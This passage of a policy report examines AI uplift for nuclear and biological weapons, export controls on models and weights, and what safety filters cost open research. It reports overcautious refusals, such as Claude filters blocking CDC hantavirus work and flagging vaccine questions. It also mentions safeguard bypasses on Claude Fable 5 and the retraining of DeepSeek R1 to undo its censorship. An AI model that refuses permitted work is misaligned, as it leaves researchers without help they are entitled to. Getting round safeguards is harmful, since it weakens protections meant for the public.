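Researchers usually give one group the internet and another group the internet plus one or more models, then set both the same task. If 10% of the first group and 20% of the second succeed, model access has doubled the success rate. The result depends heavily on the comparison chosen. Amazon's safety threshold refers to "material uplift beyond what is available through public tools or research" (Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier*). Reciting a public fact would not count, but combining many such facts might, if the comparison group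 could not have done so in the time allowed.

The best trials so far concern biology. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised laboratory trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they attempted five tasks that stood in for the process of making a virus. All the participants could use the internet, and 77 could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI with the safety classifiers switched off.

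The models did not help people complete the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with models succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). But people with models got further in most individual steps, and 68.8% of them completed a task on growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, though the true effect could plausibly be anything from a modest reduction to a large increase.

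Part of the problem was that so few people in either group completed the central tasks. The team had planned the trial expecting 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group to do so. At the actual rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The result is therefore evidence against a dramatic effect, but it doesn't rule out a smaller effect that would still be worrying.

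Another study from the same month found far greater uplift on computer-based tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for some of them. Novices with models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert results. The groups were small, with ten people on the written tests and 47 on the programming tasks.

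| Outcome | Success with models compared with internet only | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Completing the central laboratory tasks | 0.79 times | 0.24–2.62 |
| A typical laboratory task, estimated from all the results | 1.42 times | 0.74–2.62 |
| Accuracy on computer-based problems | 4.16 times | 2.63–6.87 |

The most likely explanation for the gap is that models are better at supplying answers than at teaching hands-on skills. Both groups in the laboratory named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Participants also had trouble using the models effectively. Hong and colleagues found that models often suggested the wrong materials for one of the tasks, and in Zhang and colleagues' study, models working alone often outperformed the novices who were using them.

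Both studies probably understate what is possible now, because they used models from 2025 and people have had more practice with them since. The laboratory trial also provided a fully equipped laboratory, so it did not test whether a model could help someone obtain materials or set up a laboratory.

Making a nuclear weapon would involve both sorts of work. Designing it is largely calculation, which resembles the computer-based problems. Building it resembles the laboratory tasks but requires scarcer materials and more specialised workshops. If the biology results carry over at all, a model would probably help more with designing a weapon than with building one.

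### What is public about nuclear uplift

There is very little public evidence on nuclear uplift. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of nearly 800 participants by an outside company, Nemesys Insights. The study found that the model was below Amazon's risk threshold for nuclear weapons. It also found that the model meaningfully improved the scientific and technical parts of people's plans for radiological attacks, but stayed below the overall CBRN threshold. Amazon responded by strengthening its filters and monitoring.

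This evidence is useful, but Amazon does not report how large either effect was or how it divided the participants into groups. Amazon presents the nuclear result as confirmation that its existing safeguards work, which suggests they were on during the test. If so, the result does not show what nuclear information the model contained. Nova 2.0 Lite was also not among the strongest models available.

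Other evaluations with "CBRN" in the title may contain almost nothing about nuclear weapons. In Amazon's 2025 evaluation of Nova Premier, an earlier model, experts scored 120 prompts, all of them about biology.

A good public trial of nuclear uplift would be hard to run because it would amount to repeating the Nth Country Experiment with a second group. Participants who succeeded would create Restricted Data, even those without a model, so everyone would need a clearance. Like the NNSA, the organisers would also struggle to publish questions or scores without revealing secrets.

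Herzog, Berke and colleagues (2026) observe in *AI is changing biological and nuclear risks; governance must change accordingly* that AI companies usually learn about serious risks long before governments can respond. With nuclear weapons, the government may learn first because it has the cleared specialists. In a modest precedent for openness from the 1960s, Livermore treated as unclassified the facts that the physicists in its experiment had used only unclassified sources and that they had succeeded. The NNSA could make a similarly short statement about whether a model had changed the result.

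### A state programme

Refusing to answer scientists' questions about elementary weapons physics would achieve very little if they work for a government with a serious weapons programme. Such a government can hire physicists, give them years to work and pay for the plants it needs, so a lack of basic design information is unlikely to delay it for long. It can also run an open-weight model on its own computers, where nobody else's output filter applies.

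Detailed information about producing fissile material is more valuable to a state, because production takes most of the money and time. Older controls on classified and export-controlled technology probably do more to protect this information than anything an AI company can add, because they keep the details out of public training data.

Models might still reduce the number of people a programme needs. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) argues that efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons have succeeded because fissile material is hard to acquire and large nuclear facilities are easy to see. It warns that models could soon replace some of the skilled staff who design a weapon and help to conceal the work. In the worst case, models might rival a whole design team within a few years. A smaller team would give foreign intelligence services fewer signs to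 detect, such as unusual recruitment or specialists who stop publishing.

The paper supports this with a simulation in which the technology that helps a weapons programme improves steadily while detection improves in steps, so outsiders become less certain about what a country is doing. The simulation shows how the danger could arise, but it is not evidence that it has. The claim about tacit knowledge also seems to overstate how much models would help a weapons programme, given how little they helped novices finish their work in the biology laboratory. But a state's engineers are trained, and can make much better use than novices of advice that is sometimes wrong.

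### A terrorist group

A terrorist group could not realistically build a reactor or an enrichment plant, so it would have to steal or buy fissile material. Guarding that material is the best protection against nuclear terrorism, and information matters mainly if the guards fail. Selden, who later became chief scientist of the US Air Force, thought a group could make a weapon "if they're really technically savvy and have a lot of resources".

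This example uses invented numbers to show what limiting information could add. Suppose a group has a 1 in 1,000 chance of obtaining the material, then a 1 in 10 chance of producing a sound design, and then a 1 in 5 chance of building it correctly. Its overall chance of building a weapon is 1 in 50,000. Perfect design advice from a model would raise that to 1 in 5,000, which is ten times as high but still small. Making the material ten times harder to obtain would cancel the increase.

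For a state that already had a 90% chance of producing a sound design, the same perfect advice could raise the overall chance of success by only about a ninth. The sceptics' argument is therefore much stronger for states than for terrorists. Getting the material is the main barrier for a terrorist group, but a group that obtains it may well fail because it has no one like Dobson or Selden.

Withholding one well-known fact would make little difference. It is more useful to withhold sustained help, in which a model selects sources, corrects mistakes and adapts the work to a group's resources. Filters on long conversations and reviews of whole accounts target this kind of help more directly than removing individual facts from training data does.

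### A radiological device

A radiological device scatters radioactive material without a chain reaction. It needs no plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and hospitals and factories in most countries hold radioactive sources that could contaminate an area. It would normally kill far fewer people than a nuclear explosion, but it could cause panic and an expensive clean-up. Because the material is easier to get, an attacker is more likely to be stopped by poor planning, and Amazon's study found that its model helped with planning.

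AI companies' own controls also matter more here, since the law on Restricted Data probably does not cover such devices. But removing the subject from training data would be a poor control, because doctors, firefighters and radiation safety officers need to know how contamination spreads and how to protect people from it, and the same facts could help an attacker. Screening conversations would be more selective. Locking up radioactive sources and keeping track of disused ones would help regardless of what information a model contains.

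## What do the controls cost open research?

In early 1939, the physicist Leo Szilard feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb, so he asked colleagues in the United States, Britain and France to withhold some of their results on nuclear fission, which German chemists had just discovered. Researchers who work on AI and weapons face a similar choice about what to publish today, but the law does not restrict most published science. The bigger problems so far are that researchers sometimes lose access to AI models and that outsiders cannot check many safety claims.

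### The physicists who stopped publishing

Szilard's first attempt to keep fission results secret failed. Physicists at Columbia University agreed to hold back their papers, but Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris published evidence that fission releases neutrons, which makes a chain reaction possible. In April 1939 the team published an estimate of how many neutrons are released. Within days, German physicists were writing to their government about the possibilities. By then, the Columbia group had given up and published too.

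A second attempt in 1940 did better because an organisation ran it. The American physicist Gregory Breit set up a committee under the National Research Council, and journal editors voluntarily sent it papers on fission before printing them. The carbon measurement that might have kept Germany from turning to heavy water stayed out of print, and a paper by Louis Turner of Princeton that pointed towards plutonium did not appear until 1946.

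The system had gaps. In June 1940 an American journal published the discovery of neptunium, the element next to plutonium, and British scientists protested. Withholding papers also revealed information. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing work on fission, guessed that the United States had a secret bomb project, and wrote to Stalin. A narrow filter on an AI model could have the same effect. If the model performs well in physics generally but unusually badly on one small subject, a foreign expert could infer that the subject is sensitive.

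### Leave it open or classify it

In the early 1980s, American officials worried that the Soviet Union was learning too much from open research. In 1982, researchers withdrew more than 100 papers from an optics conference in San Diego after the Defense Department objected to them. That year, a National Academy of Sciences panel concluded that universities were a minor source of leaks and that broad restrictions would damage American science.

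President Reagan adopted much the same view in September 1985. His National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189) says that "to the maximum extent possible, the products of fundamental research remain unrestricted". Under the directive, if the government needs to control the results of fundamental research it funds, it should classify them. The directive was meant to stop officials from discouraging scientists from publishing unclassified research.

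NSDD-189 makes an exception for restrictions in existing statutes, so it does not protect a professor who produces Restricted Data from open sources. It also applies to federal agencies, not private companies. A developer whose chatbot refuses to explain a published paper on reactor physics has not broken the policy, even though the refusal makes the paper a little harder to use.

### One reactor paper under the export rules

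The rules on exporting nuclear technology, known as Part 810, follow the same principle. The Department of Energy's *Assistance to Foreign Atomic Energy Activities* (2015) exempts publicly available information and technology, as well as the results of fundamental research. Information is publicly available if anyone can get it without restriction. Technology qualifies if it is published or "has been prepared for publication", so the exemption can begin before a paper is published.

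In its guidance, the Department of Energy gives the example of a university that is modelling a proposed new reactor with a foreign-owned company and will make all its results public. The department says this work is fundamental research and Part 810 does not apply. A graduate student from India could join the project without special permission.

Now suppose the company wants to review the paper first and remove anything it would like to keep as a trade secret. The physics is the same, but the work no longer counts as fundamental research. Showing the unpublished model to the Indian student could then be an export to India, which the department gives as an example of a country without general authorisation. (There were 51 generally authorised destinations after the Energy Secretary added Thailand in April 2026, according to the National Nuclear Security Administration's *U.S. Department of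 Energy streamlines American civil nuclear exports to Thailand* (2026).)

The university would probably need specific permission from the Energy Secretary. Its application would have to give the student's education, work history, citizenship and every country where the student had lived for more than six months. The student would also have to promise in writing never to use the technology for a nuclear explosive. Even without a corporate review, the project could come under Part 810 if it expanded into a related technology such as reprocessing.

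Once a paper on nuclear reactors is published, anyone may read it or train a model on it. It is less clear whether a model may freely interpret the paper for a foreign user, because the rules may cover unpublished analysis of public information. The Department of Energy raises that possibility for a company that wants to give seminars to a foreign customer, and a chatbot that analyses the paper for an engineer in India does something similar. The department does not appear to have applied the rule to chatbots. Applying it literally would make many ordinary technical conversations possible exports.

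A university that is unsure can ask the department for advice and normally gets an answer within 30 days. That wait is tolerable for a three-year research project but unworkable for someone using a chatbot.

### Are published weights published information?

The Commerce Department's separate export rules for technology with both civilian and military uses also exclude published information and fundamental research. Whether something counts as published depends mainly on whether the public can get it without restrictions, so the weights of an open-weight model seem to qualify. A university that trained a small model on public reactor papers and posted the weights would probably have a strong case under both sets of rules.

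The main objection is that model weights differ from a scientific paper. A file of billions of numbers can't teach physics to someone who reads it, but anyone with suitable hardware can run it as a working tool. Some lawyers doubted that the First Amendment protects weights because they resemble object code, and that comparison applies here too. The weights might also encode information that the developer never published elsewhere.

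The Commerce Department's January 2025 rule on the spread of AI, often called the AI Diffusion Rule, treated openly available weights as published and exempted them from its export licence requirement. The requirement covered the weights of the most advanced closed models, with a threshold of 10²⁶ training operations, but not closed models less powerful than the best open-weight one. Officials judged that the benefits of open-weight models outweighed their risks for the time being.

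This arrangement protected open research by exempting model weights that a company published, while controlling those it kept private. That makes sense if the aim is to stop a rival country from taking America's best technology, but less sense if the concern is nuclear weapons information, because the developer of a closed model can at least screen what users receive.

The licence requirement had little chance to affect anyone. In May 2025 the Commerce Department announced it would rescind the rule, saying it "would have stifled American innovation", according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. In June 2026 the law firm Mayer Brown still described the rule as under a policy of non-enforcement, which suggests the formal repeal may not have been finished.

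### Three weeks without Fable and Mythos

In June 2026 the Commerce Department used its export powers against Anthropic for reasons unrelated to nuclear weapons. Amazon's chief executive had warned officials that researchers could get past the safeguards on Claude Fable 5, creating a cybersecurity risk, according to PBS's *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive*. On 12 June the department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to Fable 5 or the more powerful Mythos 5. The order covered foreign nationals living in the United States, including Anthropic employees.

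Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone. On 26 June the department let some trusted partners and their foreign employees use Mythos 5 again. Anthropic described the approved users as American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure, which would exclude most university laboratories.

The department withdrew the licence requirement on 30 June, according to *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Cyber Security News, 2026). In a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), Anthropic said it would begin restoring access the next day. Researchers who depended on the models therefore went nearly three weeks without them, whatever their nationality or subject.

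The order's legal basis was doubtful. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) says that if the order treated a model itself as controlled technology, it was the first time the department had done so. It also notes that the department advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet was not an export, as long as the user did not receive the underlying technology or source code. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the department did not already have it. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

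For open research, the order is more worrying than the January 2025 rule was, because laboratories can read a published rule to learn what they may share and have time to prepare, which a private letter to one company doesn't allow. Just Security notes that the government had not publicly disclosed the order or the reasons for it, and that the department often uses such letters before announcing broader restrictions. If officials sent a similar letter about nuclear information, a reactor research group with foreign members could suddenly lose its main AI model without learning which answers had caused the problem.

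### How researchers publish on dangerous subjects

Safety researchers have several ways to publish without revealing dangerous information. The most common is to study a substitute, such as WMDP's questions or the medical text that other teams filtered out. Anyone can repeat these experiments, but the results may not apply to the dangerous information itself, especially information about nuclear weapons, which WMDP does not cover.

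Another approach is to publish the method and restrict the data. Researchers can download WMDP's questions freely but have to request its collection of sensitive biology papers. The Deep Ignorance team released its models but withheld the documents its filter had removed. These seem like good compromises. Other researchers can still attack the filtered models or build their own filters, though they cannot easily check which harmless documents the filter removed by mistake.

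Withholding test prompts hurts open research more, because outsiders can't tell whether the test was difficult. Anthropic could probably publish the harmless prompts used to test its nuclear classifier, or at least a sample. Questions that the classifier correctly allowed should not help anyone make a bomb, and they would let nuclear engineers judge whether the test resembled their work.

A company can also use danger as an excuse to hide a weak result. Registering the test in advance with a trusted outsider would reduce that risk, because the outsider could later confirm that the published figures include every planned measurement. The outsider would need to see the prompts, and might need a security clearance if they concern nuclear weapons.

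### What wrongful refusals cost

In the clearest reported example of a filter obstructing scientists, Claude's restrictions blocked researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) who were working with information on a pathogen during an outbreak of hantavirus, a disease that people usually catch from rodents. The Next Web's *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* reports the case, apparently relying on the *Wall Street Journal*. It does not give the number of blocked requests or establish that the refusals delayed the response to the outbreak.

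An ordinary user, pell, reported a similar experience in a forum post, *Claude Flags Hantavirus Vaccine Questions as Security Risk*. When pell asked Claude Opus 4.7 how it would develop a hantavirus vaccine, the system paused the conversation, explained that its filters sometimes stop safe chats, and offered to continue with an older model, Sonnet 4. One person's account can't establish how common the problem is, but it does show that a refusal need not end the conversation. The older model might be good enough for a student, but probably not for a specialist who chose the newer one because the problem was hard.

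If CDC staff can run into a filter during an emergency, staff at a nuclear regulator presumably can too. Someone responding to a reactor accident might need to ask about damaged fuel, radioactive releases and the risk of an accidental chain reaction within a few minutes. Without information about the accident, a classifier could flag those questions as dangerous. Anthropic's nuclear classifier has already misclassified news about the Middle East as a weapons risk.

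There seem to be no published measurements of how often chatbots refuse questions about nuclear engineering. The closest evidence is *NuclearQAv2* (Yuchi, Kucer and colleagues, 2026), an accuracy test from a team at Los Alamos National Laboratory. It put 1,239 questions based on a nuclear engineering textbook to nine models. Of these, 750 were true-or-false or yes-or-no questions, 206 were calculations and 283 needed short written answers. One calculation concerns how much natural uranium is needed to make enriched fuel, a routine question that a crude filter might block.

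| Model | Yes-or-no questions | Calculations | Short answers | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120B | 79.6% | 79.1% | 78.3% | 79.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 79.9% | 72.3% | 81.0% | 78.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 80.2% | 66.5% | 82.3% | 78.4% |
| GPT-4o | 73.1% | 67.0% | 74.8% | 72.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 38.3% | 3.1% | 51.6% | 35.5% |

The best models answered about four-fifths of the questions correctly, so they refused at most about a fifth. They probably refused far fewer, since models also make ordinary mistakes, but the scores don't distinguish refusals from mistakes. Mistral 7B scored below chance on yes-or-no questions, which suggests that many of its responses were not usable answers, and a refusal would have received the same mark. The team did not test any version of Claude.

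The top score is mildly encouraging about training-data filters. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, whose pretraining data the company said it had screened with CBRN filters, still knew introductory textbook material. It came first overall and did best on calculations. This is weak evidence, because OpenAI's screening concentrated on biology and nobody outside the company can compare the model with an unfiltered version.

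A developer could easily turn Yuchi and colleagues' questions into a refusal test by running them with its safeguards on and counting refusals separately from wrong answers. If a model refused none of the 1,239 questions, its true refusal rate on similar questions would probably be below about 0.25%. Harder questions from working engineers would be more informative, because these textbook questions are less likely to set off a filter.

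Even a small refusal rate can be irritating. At a rate of 1%, an engineer who asks 20 questions each working day would get about one refusal a week. Most would delay the engineer by only a few minutes. More seriously, engineers may stop asking certain questions or switch to an open-weight model with no output filter, and the original developer would then learn nothing about what they are doing.

### Leaving viruses out of biology models

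Filtering training data can leave gaps in a model's abilities that users can't fill by prompting. Some developers of biological models, which learn from DNA much as language models learn from text, left out data about viruses because they worried about misuse, according to Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026). The Arc Institute, for instance, excluded viruses that infect people, animals and plants from the training data for Evo 2, released in 2025. As the institute intended, Evo 2 is much worse at working with those viruses, but this also makes it less helpful to scientists studying vaccines or crop diseases.

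The protection is also incomplete because, as Axios points out, others can fine-tune a model on virus data that remains on the web. A careful developer might therefore make its model less useful to scientists without stopping a skilled team from adding the missing ability.

In 2026, a group of researchers proposed a framework that would sort biological data into tiers, leave most of it open, and limit access to the data most likely to give an AI model dangerous abilities. Jassi Pannu of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, who co-wrote the proposal, told Axios that "legitimate researchers should have access". Under such a system, a vaccine laboratory could train a model on virus data that anonymous users could not download.

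The proposal is most convincing for new data. A laboratory that has just measured how thousands of mutations affect a virus can decide who sees the results before anyone copies them. Restricting data that has been online for years would do little except inconvenience honest users. If approval took six months, a doctoral student might reasonably choose another subject. Researchers in poorer countries could also find it harder to prove that they work for a recognised institution.

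No one seems to have proposed an equivalent system for nuclear data used in AI training. This may be partly because nuclear law already has tiers, from public information through UCNI and export-controlled technology to Restricted Data. New work on enrichment would usually fall into one of them. But the law has no tier for sensitive material that is already public.

Creating a nuclear tier would be difficult, since restricting an old paper would confirm that it was sensitive. In October 2004 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission closed its online library to the public while it checked for documents that might help terrorists. It restored access in stages, but in the meantime people who follow reactor safety lost a source of evidence. A nuclear tier would do less damage if it covered only new datasets and collections, such as a large set of simulation results prepared for training a model, and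 not individual papers.

### The same tools can serve a censor

Methods that remove weapons information can remove other information too. Ball and Hackemann (2026) argue in *Position* that people who work on AI alignment are unintentionally building a toolkit for censors. They use "alignment" to mean methods for making models behave as their developers intend, including data filtering, refusal training and output filters. Developers can exclude documents about a massacre from training data in the same way they exclude documents about a bomb.

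Filtering the training data changes a model most deeply, but it is expensive and requires control of the whole training process. Fine-tuning is cheaper and easier to undo. Output filters and hidden instructions are the easiest to add because a company can change them in minutes without altering the weights.

Their main evidence comes from press reports and earlier studies about China, not from an experiment of their own. Chinese companies reportedly filter their training data with lists of politically sensitive keywords. China's internet regulator reportedly expects developers to prepare between 20,000 and 70,000 test questions, along with 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that a model must refuse, about half of which concern political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. Journalists also watched one Chinese chatbot write an answer critical of President Xi and then replace it with a refusal,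 presumably because of an output filter. China's data standards fit the argument well because their long list of banned content covers subversion but does not name nuclear weapons.

Censorship can affect models whose developers never meant to censor anything. Ball and Hackemann cite studies in which Western models gave more censored answers in simplified Chinese than in other languages, apparently because censors had already filtered so much of the Chinese text available for training. They think the problem extends beyond governments, and describe how changes to Grok's hidden instructions moved its answers towards Elon Musk's political views.

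Ball and Hackemann want developers to show independent auditors what they filter, researchers to build better tests for censorship, and users to have a choice of several competing models. They do not want alignment research to stop.

One objection to the controls is that adults should decide for themselves what to read, and that nobody asks Microsoft to inspect each document people write in Word. On this view, jailbreaks might even help protect freedom, like the private networks people use to get around internet censorship. This is a reasonable position on political speech but a poor one on weapons, because the people who would suffer from the information have not agreed to take the risk.

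The other objection is that the danger is exaggerated, because governments that want to censor AI can simply ban foreign models, as China has done, and democracies have courts and constitutions to prevent abuse. Ball and Hackemann reply that those protections depend on a strong rule of law, and that many countries lack suitable legislation. They add that the US Constitution might protect a private company that manipulated its own model.

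It is also unclear how much safety research has helped censors. China censored the internet long before chatbots existed, and keyword lists are an old technique. Showing that weapons filtering made censorship worse would require evidence that censors adopted methods they would not otherwise have had. Ball and Hackemann show only that the methods overlap.

The argument may become stronger as filters improve. In 2025 the American company Perplexity retrained DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese open-weight model, to answer questions it had been trained to avoid, which was possible because the censorship was shallow. Models trained on filtered data, as in Deep Ignorance, resist retraining much better. This helps keep knowledge of biological weapons out of a model, but it would also make censorship of the Tiananmen Square massacre harder to undo. Developers can't easily publish the technique for one purpose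 without making it available for the other.

Nuclear information also matters politically, because citizens need to know about accidents, what weapons programmes cost and where governments have tested bombs. US classification rules forbid officials from classifying information to avoid embarrassment, but no similar rule binds a company that decides what its model may discuss. A developer could reduce suspicion that its nuclear filter hides embarrassing information by publishing the general subjects that the filter covers and those that it deliberately allows. This would reveal far less than publishing the filter's keywords.

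### Which remedy would help most?

Verified access would help the researchers whom filters hinder most. A public health agency or a nuclear regulator could enrol before an emergency, so that its staff would not have to persuade a chatbot to answer during one. A government may also find a list of verified users convenient, since the first exemptions under the June 2026 order went to named partners.

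However, researchers can have bad intentions, so a company that checks someone's employer would still need to watch for worrying use. In 2026 Anthropic banned the accounts of researchers whose biological work could have helped someone develop weapons, according to Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons*. Verification also favours people at well-known institutions. A cautious company might refuse a student in a country without general authorisation under Part 810, even if the student asked only about published work.

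Narrower filters would help that student more, because nobody would have to apply for access. They would also help journalists and citizens who will never qualify as nuclear researchers. But they may also let more dangerous information through, though second checks that take little compute make that risk easier to accept.

Review before publication makes sense in a small number of cases, when someone is about to release the weights of a powerful model, a large collection of sensitive papers or a new way around safeguards, because nobody can recall these afterwards. Breit's committee is a fairly attractive precedent because it was small, expert and voluntary, and it dealt with a definite danger. But it worked partly because a few dozen physicists in a few countries did nearly all the relevant research. AI research has many thousands of authors, who often post their papers online before any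 journal sees them.

Compulsory review of ordinary papers would burden open research much more and could backfire legally. Under Part 810, research may lose its exemption from export controls when a corporate sponsor can remove results before publication. If AI companies demanded that right over university studies of their models, a review meant to make nuclear research safer could bring some of it under those controls. A reviewer who could advise on the risks but not veto publication would be less likely to cause this problem.

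For nuclear engineering, narrower filters look like the best place to start, along with verified access for people whose work comes close to restricted information. Both depend on knowing how often the current filters block legitimate work. Researchers could find out with little effort, and without revealing any secrets, by running a public set of engineering questions through the main chatbots and reporting the refusals.
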